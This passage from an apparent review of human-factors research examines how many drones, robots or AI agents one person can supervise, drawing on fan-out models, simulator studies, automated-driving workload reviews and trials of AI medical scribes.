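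One of the displays was meant to prevent overload by highlighting future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggesting how to reschedule them. In the busier session, its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed help at that moment. The display thus contributed to overload, and several large queues built up late in the session when a number of difficult changes came together.

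Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. Queues also get longer as drones are added, so the waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured with four drones would be too short to use in the formula for eight.

Delays in noticing requests also make utilisation misleading. Suppose the rescue operator has six drones and takes one minute on average to notice each request. Adding this delay to the queue reduces the number of drones searching unattended from 4.3 to 3.5. The share of time the operator is busy also falls, from 76% to 62%, because the drones spend longer waiting and need help less often. A manager who saw only this figure might conclude that the operator could supervise another drone.

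### Mixed and cooperating teams

When a team mixes different kinds of machines, Crandall and colleagues test whether each machine's neglect time is long enough for the operator to interact with all the others. Suppose the rescue service adds a ground robot that needs 60 seconds of attention and can then be left for 120. The operator can manage it alongside four drones, because the drones together need 108 seconds. Each drone also passes the test, since it can be left for 153 seconds and the other three drones and the robot need 141. Adding a fifth drone would raise these totals to 135 and 168 seconds, so both the robot and the drones would fail the test.

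Crandall and colleagues then checked whether measurements with single robots could predict how a team would do. While 13 people divided their time between a robot and other tasks, the researchers measured how quickly the robot's performance declined during neglect and recovered during interaction. They used these measurements to predict how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals in a maze. Another 24 people then ran the teams.

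The predictions were close in the simpler mazes. In complex mazes, people with the less capable robots finished much sooner than predicted because they found a strategy that needed less attention. They stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and ignored each one until a goal appeared near it. In the model, the robots' tasks were independent, but in fact any robot could collect any goal.

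More often, dependence between machines adds to the operator's work. If two robots push a box from either end, neglecting one stops both. Researchers call this extra work coordination demand, and define it as the share of a machine's neglect time that the operator must spend on the machines that cooperate with it. If the operator spends 51 of a drone's 153 seconds of neglect time keeping a partner in position, the coordination demand is one-third. It is zero for independent machines, and one if the operator can never leave the group alone.

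Software can take over some of this coordination, as in the linked pair of drones that Porat and colleagues tested. The operator then interacts with the pair as a unit, which the ordinary fan-out formula doesn't cover. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, criticises the older models for covering only one-to-one interaction.

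### What the operator believes about the machine

The users who redirected Olsen and Wood's robots early were acting on their own estimate of what the robots could do. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) add that estimate to the model. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out a person achieves falls further below this limit as the gap between estimate and ability grows. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

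Suppose the rescue operator believes that the drone can be left for only 90 seconds, although it could search for 153. Returning every 90 seconds gives a fan-out of 4.3, which is 2.4 drones fewer than if the operator trusted the drone for the full 153 seconds. The service could recover some of that difference without changing the drone, by showing the operator how it performs. An operator who overrates the drone returns too late, leaving it idle or in difficulty in the meantime.

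For the same reason, a manufacturer's endurance test is a poor guide to staffing. It measures the machine's ability but leaves out the operator's estimate, much like Olsen and Wood's first attempt with randomly placed robots.

### The economists' version

Economists have a similar model of managers. In Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, workers solve the problems they can and take the rest to a manager who knows more. If each worker meets one problem per unit of time, the manager's span is:

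span = 1 / (time per question × share of problems workers cannot solve)

Suppose an insurer's AI agents each handle one claim an hour and pass the 20% that they can't settle to a clerk, who spends six minutes, or 0.1 hours, on each. Each agent then uses 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of the clerk's time, so the clerk can supervise 50 agents. If the agents improve and pass on only 10%, the span doubles to 100.

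This is another form of fan-out, since both formulas divide the supervisor's time by the share that one subordinate needs, and the supervisor is fully occupied in both. But the economists' question is how a firm should organise knowledge, so the share of problems that workers can't solve is partly a choice. An employer can pay to train workers to solve more problems themselves, or employ more managers to handle the ones they can't.

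Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs have extended this theory to AI. An AI agent may do the routine work and bring hard cases to a person, or a person may do the work and bring hard cases to the AI. The formula for the clerk's span applies only to the first arrangement. In the second, the AI's computing capacity limits the span, rather than a clerk's working day.

### Competence, workload and unpredictability

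Fan-out rises whenever a system requires less input from its operator, which may be because it has become more capable or because someone has allowed it to make more decisions on its own. Miller and Parasuraman, who study how people delegate to machines, separate these cases by relating three quantities: the competence of the person and machine together, the operator's workload, and how unpredictable the system is to the operator. For a given level of competence, handing more of the work to the system lowers the operator's workload but makes the result harder to predict. A better design can sometimes reduce both workload and unpredictability, for example with a display that shows at a glance what each drone is going to do.

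Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, explains that the trade is hard to avoid because delegation saves work only if the supervisor gives up some authority to decide. In his example, a traveller going to Los Angeles can tell an assistant to arrange arrival by Monday, or can specify the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The detailed instructions leave fewer surprises but take more of the traveller's time, and approving every choice takes even more.

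Miller describes three ways to delegate more: give the machine a broader task, let it act with less approval, or put more resources under its control. The approval required can vary from one part of a mission to the next. In his example, a drone sent to photograph a target might need permission to take off but choose its route without approval, and it might only recommend how to take the picture. Researchers have built and tested interfaces that let operators set such limits during a mission.

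The rescue service can raise fan-out quickly by giving the drone more authority. If the drone settles half of its questions without the operator, the average time between requests roughly doubles to 306 seconds and fan-out becomes 12.3, the same as with the better drone. The formula gives the same result whether the drone has learned to recognise a walker or has stopped asking the operator if it has seen one.

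### Fatigue and unreported errors

None of these models includes fatigue. In them, interaction time is the same in the first minute of a shift as in the seventh hour. A tired operator is likely to take longer and miss more, so a span that someone can manage for half an hour may be too wide for a night shift. The experiments were too short to show this effect. Olsen and Wood's early participants worked for two hours at most, Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted half an hour, and Crandall and colleagues' robot sessions lasted five or ten minutes.

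Of these models, only the revision by Cummings and Mitchell includes lost awareness, and only in part. They counted it only when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, which left out cases where the operator was busy with one drone and unaware of trouble with another.

The models also depend on systems stopping or asking for help when something goes wrong. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots never crashed, and it was obvious when one had stopped. A real drone might photograph a missing walker, classify the shape as a rock and keep searching. In the models, this counts as working well, and the mistake even lengthens the drone's neglect time.

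Suppose that the insurer's agents recognise only a quarter of the 20% of claims they cannot settle, and settle the other three quarters wrongly. The clerk now receives questions about 5% of claims, and the formula gives a span of 200 agents instead of 50. Together, those 200 agents would settle 30 claims an hour wrongly. To find the errors, the clerk would have to check claims that the agents had reported as settled, and none of the formulas includes the time this takes.

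## Experiments in which one person supervises several vehicles or robots

Experiments give widely different estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared seven sets of simulator studies and found maximums ranging from one vehicle to 12. They attribute much of this variation to differences in how much of the work the software did.

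### Steering, waypoints and mission goals

Cummings and colleagues divide the control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the drone stable in flight. The middle loop takes it along a route and around forbidden areas. The outermost loop covers the mission, such as where to point the camera and what to do about a suspicious vehicle. If an inner loop fails, the loops around it fail too, so an operator who has to steer must put steering first.

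Each loop needs a different kind of attention. Steering takes practised skill and allows almost no breaks. An operator who sets waypoints (points on a map for the drone to fly to) works in short bursts and can look away between them. An operator who sets a goal, such as "search the north slope", doesn't have to plan the route but must judge whether the pictures justify a change of plan. In 2007, Cummings and colleagues thought software generally could not make such judgements.

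The table shows how the studies divided the work. "Approval" means that the software proposes an action and waits for the operator's consent. "Veto" means that it acts unless the operator objects in time.

| Task in the simulator | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small army drones, no aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| The same drones with an autopilot | Approval | Operator | 2 |
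| The same drones with automatic alerts | Operator | Approval | 2 |
| Drones with varying automation | Approval or veto | Approval | 4 |
| Armed drones | Approval | Approval | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Approval | Choice of options, or approval | 5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Software alone | Approval or veto | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Veto | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Approval | 12 |

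Software kept the vehicles stable in every study, so none of these figures applies to an operator who steers. Cummings and colleagues say operators could supervise eight or more vehicles instead of five because the software acted without waiting for approval. Automating navigation seems to matter most, because the operators with 12 missiles still had to approve mission decisions.

The highest figures also come from unusual vehicles. Missiles and search munitions fly fast and don't return, which leaves little time or fuel for an operator to intervene. The study of search munitions assumed that the munitions could detect targets and divide the work among themselves, which no vehicle in service could do at the time.

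Cummings and colleagues call their comparison a meta-analysis, but they did not combine the results statistically. They assigned the automation levels themselves after the studies were done, and "most vehicles" usually meant the largest number at which experts judged performance acceptable. Some of the same researchers got a lower number for the air-defence mission with a stricter measure that penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays. They predicted the best results with two to four drones and a marked decline beyond five.

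### Adding robots to one person's team

The studies in the table differ in vehicles and tasks as well as automation. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) kept all three constant and varied only the number of robots. Twelve people, ten of them students, used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from an unfamiliar maze. The operator chose a destination and the robot found its own way there. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying a target in a picture. Each session lasted eight minutes. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

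The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average times that Crandall and Cummings report.

| Robots | Interaction time | Time working unattended | Time waiting | Operator busy | Robots at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 74% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 84% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 90% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 93% | 4.0 |

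Operators collected just under eight objects with two robots, more with four, and more still with six, although the last gain narrowly missed statistical significance. They collected no more with eight robots than with six. They also left more robots behind when they had six or eight, so the best overall scores came from teams of four to six.

Interaction time did not grow with team size, although Olsen and Goodrich's account of regaining context suggests it would. Operators took about 1.7 seconds to choose the next robot at every team size, perhaps because the display showed beside each robot's button whether that robot needed help. Waiting time increased with team size instead.

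The fan-out formula has a weakness in that its result depends on how many robots were in use when these times were measured. It gives 2.2 robots with the times measured with two robots and 4.3 with those measured with eight. When waiting time is included, the result is always below two, but adding a robot that waits a third of the time can still be worthwhile because it still collects objects.

Crandall and Cummings did not ask about workload, but operators in their best-scoring teams were busy 84% to 90% of the time, well above the 70% at which other studies found that performance suffers. Operators who took longer to find the cities scored lower (a correlation of about −0.72). Software that helps to identify targets might therefore have raised the score without better robot navigation.

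*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a more modern display. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer images to the real room, and sees a miniature city with drones moving around its buildings. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, supervised fleets of five, ten and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each. The drones inspected buildings automatically. The pilots launched them after charging, changed their routes and flew them by hand when satellite positioning failed.

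The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots which drones had stopped, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute. After each session, the pilots rated their workload on the ten-point Bedford scale, which is based on how much mental capacity they had to spare.

| Drones | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected by the fleet (calculated) | Awareness of drone status (out of 1) | Workload (1 to 10) |
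|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. Ten looks doubtful, because almost all of the drop in awareness of drone status in their data came between five and ten drones. Output per drone barely changed over that range, so a manager who watched only output would not have noticed the loss.

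Output per drone was lower with 15 drones than with 10, but the operators may not have been the cause. The 15 drones covered about 91% of the buildings' 532 inspection points, so some drones may have run out of work.

The pilots also supervised differently as the fleet grew. One pilot rerouted five drones to finish the smaller buildings first, but gave up on such improvements with a large fleet and concentrated on safety. Xu and colleagues did not test an ordinary display, so they cannot show that the miniature city helped.

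### Two people sharing the robots

An employer can also add a second operator and leave the number of robots unchanged. Whetten and colleagues compared 16 people who worked alone with 32 who worked in pairs. All of them used six simulated robots to search buildings for bombs, and most people steered the robots by hand near a bomb. Half of the tests added eight mine-sweeping robots, which searched any area the operator drew on the map. A "commander" also asked questions in a chat window, and the number of answers indicated how much spare capacity people had.

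In the first 20 minutes, a person working alone with the six bomb robots found an average of five bombs, and a pair found 7.1. With both types of robot, one person found 28 mines and a pair found 30.5. The second person increased the number of mines found by only 9% but doubled the labour.

Adding a second person lowered the workload. With both types of robot, members of a pair answered 42% more of the commander's questions than people working alone. They rated their mental activity 36% lower and their time pressure 27% lower. Each person also controlled over a third fewer robots. Whetten and colleagues emphasise that performance did not decline with this narrower span, which is true of the pair as a whole, but the number of mines found per person almost halved.

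The task itself was part of the reason. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings, and once people had cleared those mines, the rest were scattered and hard to find. The researchers call this task diffusion, and it left the second person with the hardest part of the search.

Many pairs divided the work by type of robot. The member who found more mines averaged 26, while the other averaged four. Pairs with a more unequal division of the mine-sweepers found more mines (a correlation of 0.89), but there was no such pattern for bombs. The link for mines is weak evidence that specialising helps, because there were only 16 pairs across both versions of the task and a pair that used many mine-sweepers could score highly on both measures.

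The pairs in the experiment had spare capacity but little opportunity to use it, so Whetten and colleagues used a computer simulation to examine how useful such capacity could be. In the simulation, a fully occupied operator returns to a robot only when the robot's performance has dropped to the minimum. An operator with fewer robots can return earlier and keep each one working at a higher level.

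Total output was highest when the operator had half their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for communication.

This result depends heavily on how much a robot gains from extra attention. With the values the researchers chose, a fully occupied operator raises each robot to only a tenth of its best performance before moving on, so extra attention can improve performance a great deal. The mountain rescue drone, which searches well by itself, would gain much less. The simulation shows that spare capacity can increase output, but the study did not confirm this with human operators.

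### Delegation by named plays

An operator can also save attention by giving one instruction to a whole group. Researchers call this a delegation interface or playbook, after the named plays that a sports team rehearses. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, describe a design for an army operator with two ground robots and a helicopter drone. It works as follows:

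1. The operator chooses a type of mission, such as reconnaissance or a search for roadside bombs.
2. The operator fills in the settings that this mission requires. For a mountain search, these might be the area, the time limit and the lowest safe altitude.
3. The operator decides the remaining details or leaves them to the software, which completes the plan.
4. When the operator starts the mission, the planning panel changes to an overview of the robots.
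5. If something goes wrong, the operator can open the details for one robot and take over.

An on-screen assistant suggests the next step and highlights urgent problems. The operator can turn it off. The operator can also give broad instructions when busy and more detailed ones when there is more time.

Freedy and colleagues report no test of this design. They cite a 2005 experiment using a capture-the-flag game that partly supported the idea, but warn that delegation could still create uneven workload or long delays when operators switch between tasks.

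Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, tested a simple group command. Eleven people used three simulated robots to chase three opponents through a maze, and two robots had to be near an opponent to catch it. At random moments, the operators had to play Tetris and could neither see nor command the robots. The robots' abilities ranged from none, which meant people had to steer them, to a full set that let them search by themselves, follow opponents, free themselves when stuck and move together on one command.

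Games tended to be shorter with more autonomy. Very few people used the group command in a version where the robots stopped and waited after a group move. More people used it when the robots resumed searching by themselves. With the full set of abilities, the robots made many more contacts with opponents while the operator was playing Tetris than they did without the group command, but fewer while the operator was attending to them. Goodrich and colleagues infer that operators spent more of their time planning and that their plans worked better without supervision. They did not measure workload in this experiment.

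In one experiment, 30 people planned routes for three robots, which had to cross dangerous ground and arrive at three places together or in a set order. One display was a map on which people could change a robot's path, and the software then adjusted the other robots' paths. With the other displays, the software chose the paths, and people saw possible arrival times, the danger to each robot, or a graph of both.

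People rated their workload on the NASA-TLX significantly higher with the map, and they produced more dangerous plans with it. Handing over a decision here reduced workload and improved the result. But the researchers judged plans by the total danger to the team, which the software could calculate exactly. Control over the paths might have been more useful if an operator had known something that the software did not. The experiment also covered only planning, not the supervision of moving robots.

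### Ground stations that respond to the operator

With a playbook, the operator decides when to delegate more, whereas an adaptive ground station changes its display in response to the operator and the mission. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of one such station with 30 volunteers recruited at a Korean university. Each volunteer supervised six simulated drones that flew themselves. When a drone reached a marked zone, the volunteer had a few seconds to check a photograph for a target and press a button. Each session included 170 of these checks.

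The adaptive station tracked the volunteer's gaze and recommended which drone to attend to first. It also showed the time left for each check and changed the screen's colour as time ran out.

| Measure | Ordinary station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Checks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Checks answered correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm |
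| Fan-out | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The gains in performance are small but statistically significant. The evidence on workload is weaker, because Lim and colleagues inferred it only from eye measurements. Smaller pupils suggest less effort, but the volunteers' eyes also moved 9% faster, and the researchers had predicted slower movement. Blinking and the time spent looking at one spot did not change significantly.

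Volunteers rated the change of screen colour as the most helpful feature and scored the recommendations much lower. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a simple warning that any station could include. Practice may also explain the benefit, because the article's procedure lists the ordinary station first, although the article elsewhere describes the order of the sessions as random.

### Changing swarms and different vehicles

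In all these experiments, the number of systems stayed the same throughout a session. In practice, drones fail, return to charge or join a mission late. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, asked whether such changes affect workload. They showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips of drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones varied between four and 24.

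After a small increase in the number of drones, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher. For example, 10 drones tended to feel like less work after 8 than after 12. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a gradual increase eases people in, while some of the load from a larger swarm persists after it shrinks. Alternatively, people may keep each rating close to the one they gave a few seconds earlier.

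The results for large changes in the number of drones are harder to interpret. The researchers had predicted that larger changes would shift workload further from its usual level, but the differences shrank. They attribute this to a mental reset and count it as support for their prediction. Accuracy fell after increases of eight or more drones and improved after decreases of the same size. They report no significance tests for these patterns.

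The clips test short-term perception. Viewers gave no commands and had no mission. Hunt and colleagues also note that software could usually detect a missing drone. The rescue service should not choose a shift pattern based on this study, but it might reasonably test whether operators cope better when drones join one at a time.

Another short perceptual study, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), compares types of vehicle. Eighteen participants monitored either a self-driving car or a drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles approached it, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. Some trials used camera views, some used a vest that vibrated on the side of the danger, and some used both.

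People rated their workload higher and their awareness lower for the drone than for the car. Workload ratings, averaged over the three displays, were 5.6 for the drone and 4.7 for the car. Other drones could approach from 14 positions at three heights, while cars could approach from eight positions on the ground. This suggests that ten drones may be harder to watch than ten cars, even if both need help equally often. But participants watched only one vehicle at a time and never switched between a car and a drone within a trial, so the study cannot show how supervising a mixed fleet would affect the operator.

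The vest raised people's ratings of their own awareness without changing their workload. With the drone, people who wore the vest and had their screens turned off rated their awareness at 21.5 on average, while people with four camera views and no vest rated theirs at 16.0. These ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the accuracy of people's reports.

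### When more autonomy does not widen the span

The review by Cummings and colleagues shows that spans generally widen as software takes over more of the work. Several experiments show exceptions.

One exception involves the delay in returning attention to a robot. Goodrich and colleagues had 16 people guide a robot through a maze while they solved arithmetic problems. Some steered the robot, and others set waypoints and could then ignore it for a while. Without an alert, the people who used waypoints took significantly longer to notice that the robot had stopped than those who steered. They had more time for the arithmetic, but the robot stood idle longer. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference, though such alerts work only if the robot can detect that it is stuck.

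Supervising a mix of vehicle types can also use up the attention that autonomy saves. Whetten and colleagues' mine-sweepers needed much less input than the bomb robots, but people found the task significantly more taxing when they had both. They also had 14 robots instead of six, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of number. Cummings and colleagues found no experiments on mixed fleets of drones, and they suggest that variety may limit operators more than the number of vehicles does. Mixed fleets have been used outside the laboratory, for example in a field exercise with a swarm of about 100 robots.

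Some tasks don't need more vehicles. Whetten and colleagues' six bomb robots had only five buildings to search, and Xu and colleagues' 15 drones had nearly finished their inspection. Better autonomy could let an operator supervise 30 drones for that inspection, but the extra 15 would have almost nothing to inspect. The employer would gain more by keeping the fleet small and letting the operator do less.

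Giving the software more authority can also worsen results. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, described in the Cummings review, people supervising up to four drones had better performance and awareness when the software waited for approval than when it acted unless vetoed. Cummings and Mitchell found the opposite for scheduling and carrying out tasks. Requiring approval gives the operator more to do, so it may suit a small fleet but overload someone supervising a large one.

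Operators may also approve a proposal without checking it. In Dunlap's study of armed drones, which the review also covers, operators became used to accepting proposals that were usually correct. At the higher levels of automation, they attacked more objects that were not targets. A count of drones per operator would not reveal these mistakes.

### Students, short sessions and harmless mistakes

Most of the participants were young and had university backgrounds, and few had flown drones professionally, so the experiments may overstate how many vehicles professionals would agree to supervise. Most of the professional pilots who tried Xu and colleagues' display considered five drones realistic for actual flights, while two amateurs preferred 15, the largest fleet. One professional said they would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

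The sessions were also too short to show fatigue. They lasted about seven to ten minutes in the studies by Crandall and Cummings, Xu and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues. The researchers scheduled frequent events to collect enough data, so the sessions don't show what happens to an operator who waits hours between faults.

Mistakes had no real consequences. In Crandall and Cummings' scoring, each lost robot cancelled out one collected object. If it had cancelled out ten, the larger teams would have lost far more points for the robots they left behind, and the best team size would probably have been smaller.

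## Experiments in which automation takes tasks from an operator

Many operators supervise only one machine. When its automation improves, they do fewer tasks in the same job, so the benefit has to be a lower workload, better results or both. Most of the evidence comes from driving, where a person still has one car no matter how much of the driving it does.

### Workload in automated driving

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. Highly automated cars, as de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) define them, control their speed and steering at the same time. Their paper, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, combined results from simulators and real roads to find out how much the two kinds of automation reduce drivers' workload. In 32 studies, drivers rated their workload on the NASA-TLX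 or a similar scale. Twelve studies gave drivers small tasks on a screen in the car, such as comparing two figures, to do whenever they could spare the attention.

| Driving mode | Self-reported workload (0 to 100) | On-screen tasks completed (manual = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 43.5 | 100 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 38.6 | 112 |
| Highly automated | 22.7 | 261 |

Cruise control does little to reduce the driver's workload because the driver still has to look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds or so. When the car also steers, the driver can look elsewhere for longer. Drivers reported less workload with high automation than with manual control in all 15 studies that compared the two.

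The averages in the table come from different sets of studies, because few studies tested all three modes. In the 15 studies that compared manual and highly automated driving directly, the average rating fell from 47.3 to 22.7. But much of that drop comes from six sets of results that Mark Young and Neville Stanton, who study how people work with machines, collected in a simulator. Their drivers' ratings fell from 61.3 to 15.3. In the other nine studies, ratings fell from 37.9 to 27.6, or about ten points. (These averages are calculated from the values that de Winter and colleagues list.)

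*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a later review of 41 articles with 1,482 participants, found even less relief from workload. Nineteen of the articles report driving on real roads. The review covers partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. The table shows differences from manual driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive number means less workload with automation.

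| Workload measure | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.04 | No |
| Drivers' own ratings | 0.23 | No |
| Physiological signals | −0.03 | No |
| Responses to a signal | −0.13 | Yes |
| Drivers' own ratings, with another task in both modes | 0.58 | Yes |
| Drivers' own ratings, with no other task | 0.06 | No |

The last two rows help explain why the reviews differ. Partial automation made driving feel easier when people had something else to do at the same time, but made almost no difference when they only had to drive or supervise. Young and Stanton's drivers had figures to compare in every mode, which may be one reason their ratings fell so far.

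Results from the response test are hard to interpret. Drivers react to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, and researchers normally take slow reactions as a sign of high workload. Vasta and Biondi point out that drivers may also react slowly because their workload is so low that they have stopped paying attention.

The two reviews also classify systems differently, and some simulator studies are "highly automated" in one and "partially automated" in the other. The driver's duties matter more than the label. Automation removes most of the driver's work if the driver may read a book while the car drives, but it replaces steering with monitoring if the driver must watch the road. A mountain rescue operator who must watch the drone throughout its flight has likewise exchanged steering for monitoring.

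Neither review establishes how operators experience automation in everyday use. Nearly all the studies in the older review took place in simulators, and sessions averaged only an hour. In the newer review, tests for publication bias suggest that some studies with no significant result were never published. In a road study of 16 people that Vasta and Biondi describe, only those already used to the automation said that it lowered their workload.

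### Where drivers' spare attention goes

In Vasta and Biondi's analysis, drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often or for longer, a medium-sized difference of 0.51 standard deviations. They also did more unrelated things, such as using a phone, but this increase was significant only in simulators (0.76), not on real roads (0.11). The simulator figure comes from only three groups of drivers.

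Drivers do more things unrelated to driving when the car seems to require no input from them. De Winter and colleagues describe a test-track study in which 12 people drove a highly automated car for up to two hours. Ten reached into a rear compartment, eight ate and six sent texts or emails. With cruise control, only one or two of 12 did such things. In another test, eight of 30 people fell asleep even though researchers had warned them that the steering might fail and that they would then have to intervene.

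Spare attention can also improve a driver's awareness. Researchers asked 12 people in a military convoy to report objects such as barrels and cones along the route. They spotted 47% of the objects when the vehicle followed the convoy automatically and 39% when they drove it themselves. So automation's effect on awareness depends partly on what the driver is asked to do with the time it frees.

Drivers who look away from the road while the car drives itself can respond too late in an emergency. When the vehicle ahead braked hard just as the automation failed, drivers of a highly automated car took 1.60 seconds from first seeing the danger to braking, compared with 0.85 seconds for manual drivers. In another simulator, the automation failed and sounded a warning two seconds before a bend, and all five drivers went off the road. But inattentive drivers who had five or seven seconds' notice of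 an obstacle avoided it. De Winter and colleagues conclude that almost everyone crashes if the automation fails with very little time to respond, but almost everyone copes if warned in time.

That conclusion depends on the car detecting its own problem in time. An automated car that misinterprets what its sensors detect may warn the driver too late, as happened in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

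### AI scribes and doctors' workload

Vendors sell AI scribes to hospitals as a way to reduce doctors' workload. A scribe records the conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. The doctor sees the same patients and no longer does most of the typing, but has to check the draft for mistakes.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial, led by Paul Lukac of UCLA Health, with 238 doctors from 14 specialties. A third used Microsoft's scribe DAX, a third used a rival, Nabla, and the rest wrote notes as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. The trial measured task load and burnout as secondary outcomes. In *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, UCLA Health, which ran the trial, claims only "potential benefits" of both tools for burnout and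 work-related stress.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a second trial, from the University of Wisconsin, which received no funding from the scribe's maker. According to the medical site Consultant360, the scribe reduced exhaustion and disengagement from other people but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. Exhaustion builds up over weeks, so this result is only indirect evidence about the workload of writing a note.

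The best summary of the evidence on workload itself is Gong, Bang and Lee's *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026). They found 21 studies of health workers and AI tools that used established questionnaires, but could combine NASA-TLX ratings from only two of the studies of AI scribes. Clinicians with a scribe reported significantly less time pressure and effort. Mental demand also fell on average, but with so little data the true effect could be anything from a very large drop to a large increase.

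Gong and colleagues rate the evidence that scribes reduce workload as moderately certain and the evidence on burnout as less certain. Most of the clinicians in these studies had volunteered to try the tool early. Clinicians who expect a scribe to help are more likely to volunteer, and perhaps more likely to report that it helped.

Reported time savings can also exceed measured ones. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians said they saved hours a week outside clinic time. The software's logs showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures cover different groups and partly different hours, so they need not match, but an employer who planned staffing around the clinicians' estimates could overestimate the time saved. The study found no significant change in burnout.

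Saving time may not be the main way AI scribes relieve clinicians. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports modest time savings for more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes, compared with 6,770 who did not. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, says these savings are unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout. A doctor who no longer types during a consultation has one thing to attend to instead of two, which could be a relief even if the day is no shorter.

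An employer can still fill the time saved by automation with more work. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. The clinicians also agreed more readily that they could fit in additional patients if the need was urgent. If a scribe saves 13.6 minutes a day, one extra 15-minute appointment uses up that time and adds another note to check.

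### Why less to do can mean worse performance

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", using process plants and aircraft as her main examples. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate, which are often the hardest. They install a controller because it outperforms the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator gets little practice at manual control, but has to take over when conditions are abnormal and skill matters most. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

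Gong and colleagues apply her argument to medicine and call the work of checking AI output "verification burden". Well-written text is easy to accept without much thought, so a doctor may put effort into checking a note and still miss an error. But none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with an established questionnaire, so the idea remains a plausible explanation rather than a finding.

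Young and Stanton suggested that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an undemanding task, leaving too little when something suddenly goes wrong. The usual view is that this capacity is fixed, so an easier task leaves more of it spare. To test their theory, they measured how many figure comparisons drivers answered correctly per second of looking at the figures. Drivers of more automated cars did more comparisons in total, but fewer per second of looking. That fits the theory, although drivers with plenty of time may have seen no reason to hurry.

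Drowsiness could have a similar effect. In one simulator study that de Winter and colleagues cite, 25 people pressed a switch when a red lamp came on. They took 1.06 seconds when driving manually and 1.73 seconds with high automation. Many complained of feeling drowsy, even though each automated session lasted only about ten minutes.

Joel Warm and his co-authors found that watching for rare signals over a long period is hard mental work, and that people who do it report high workload and stress. They think watchers miss signals because the effort exhausts them, whereas in underload theories the cause is that the task demands too little.

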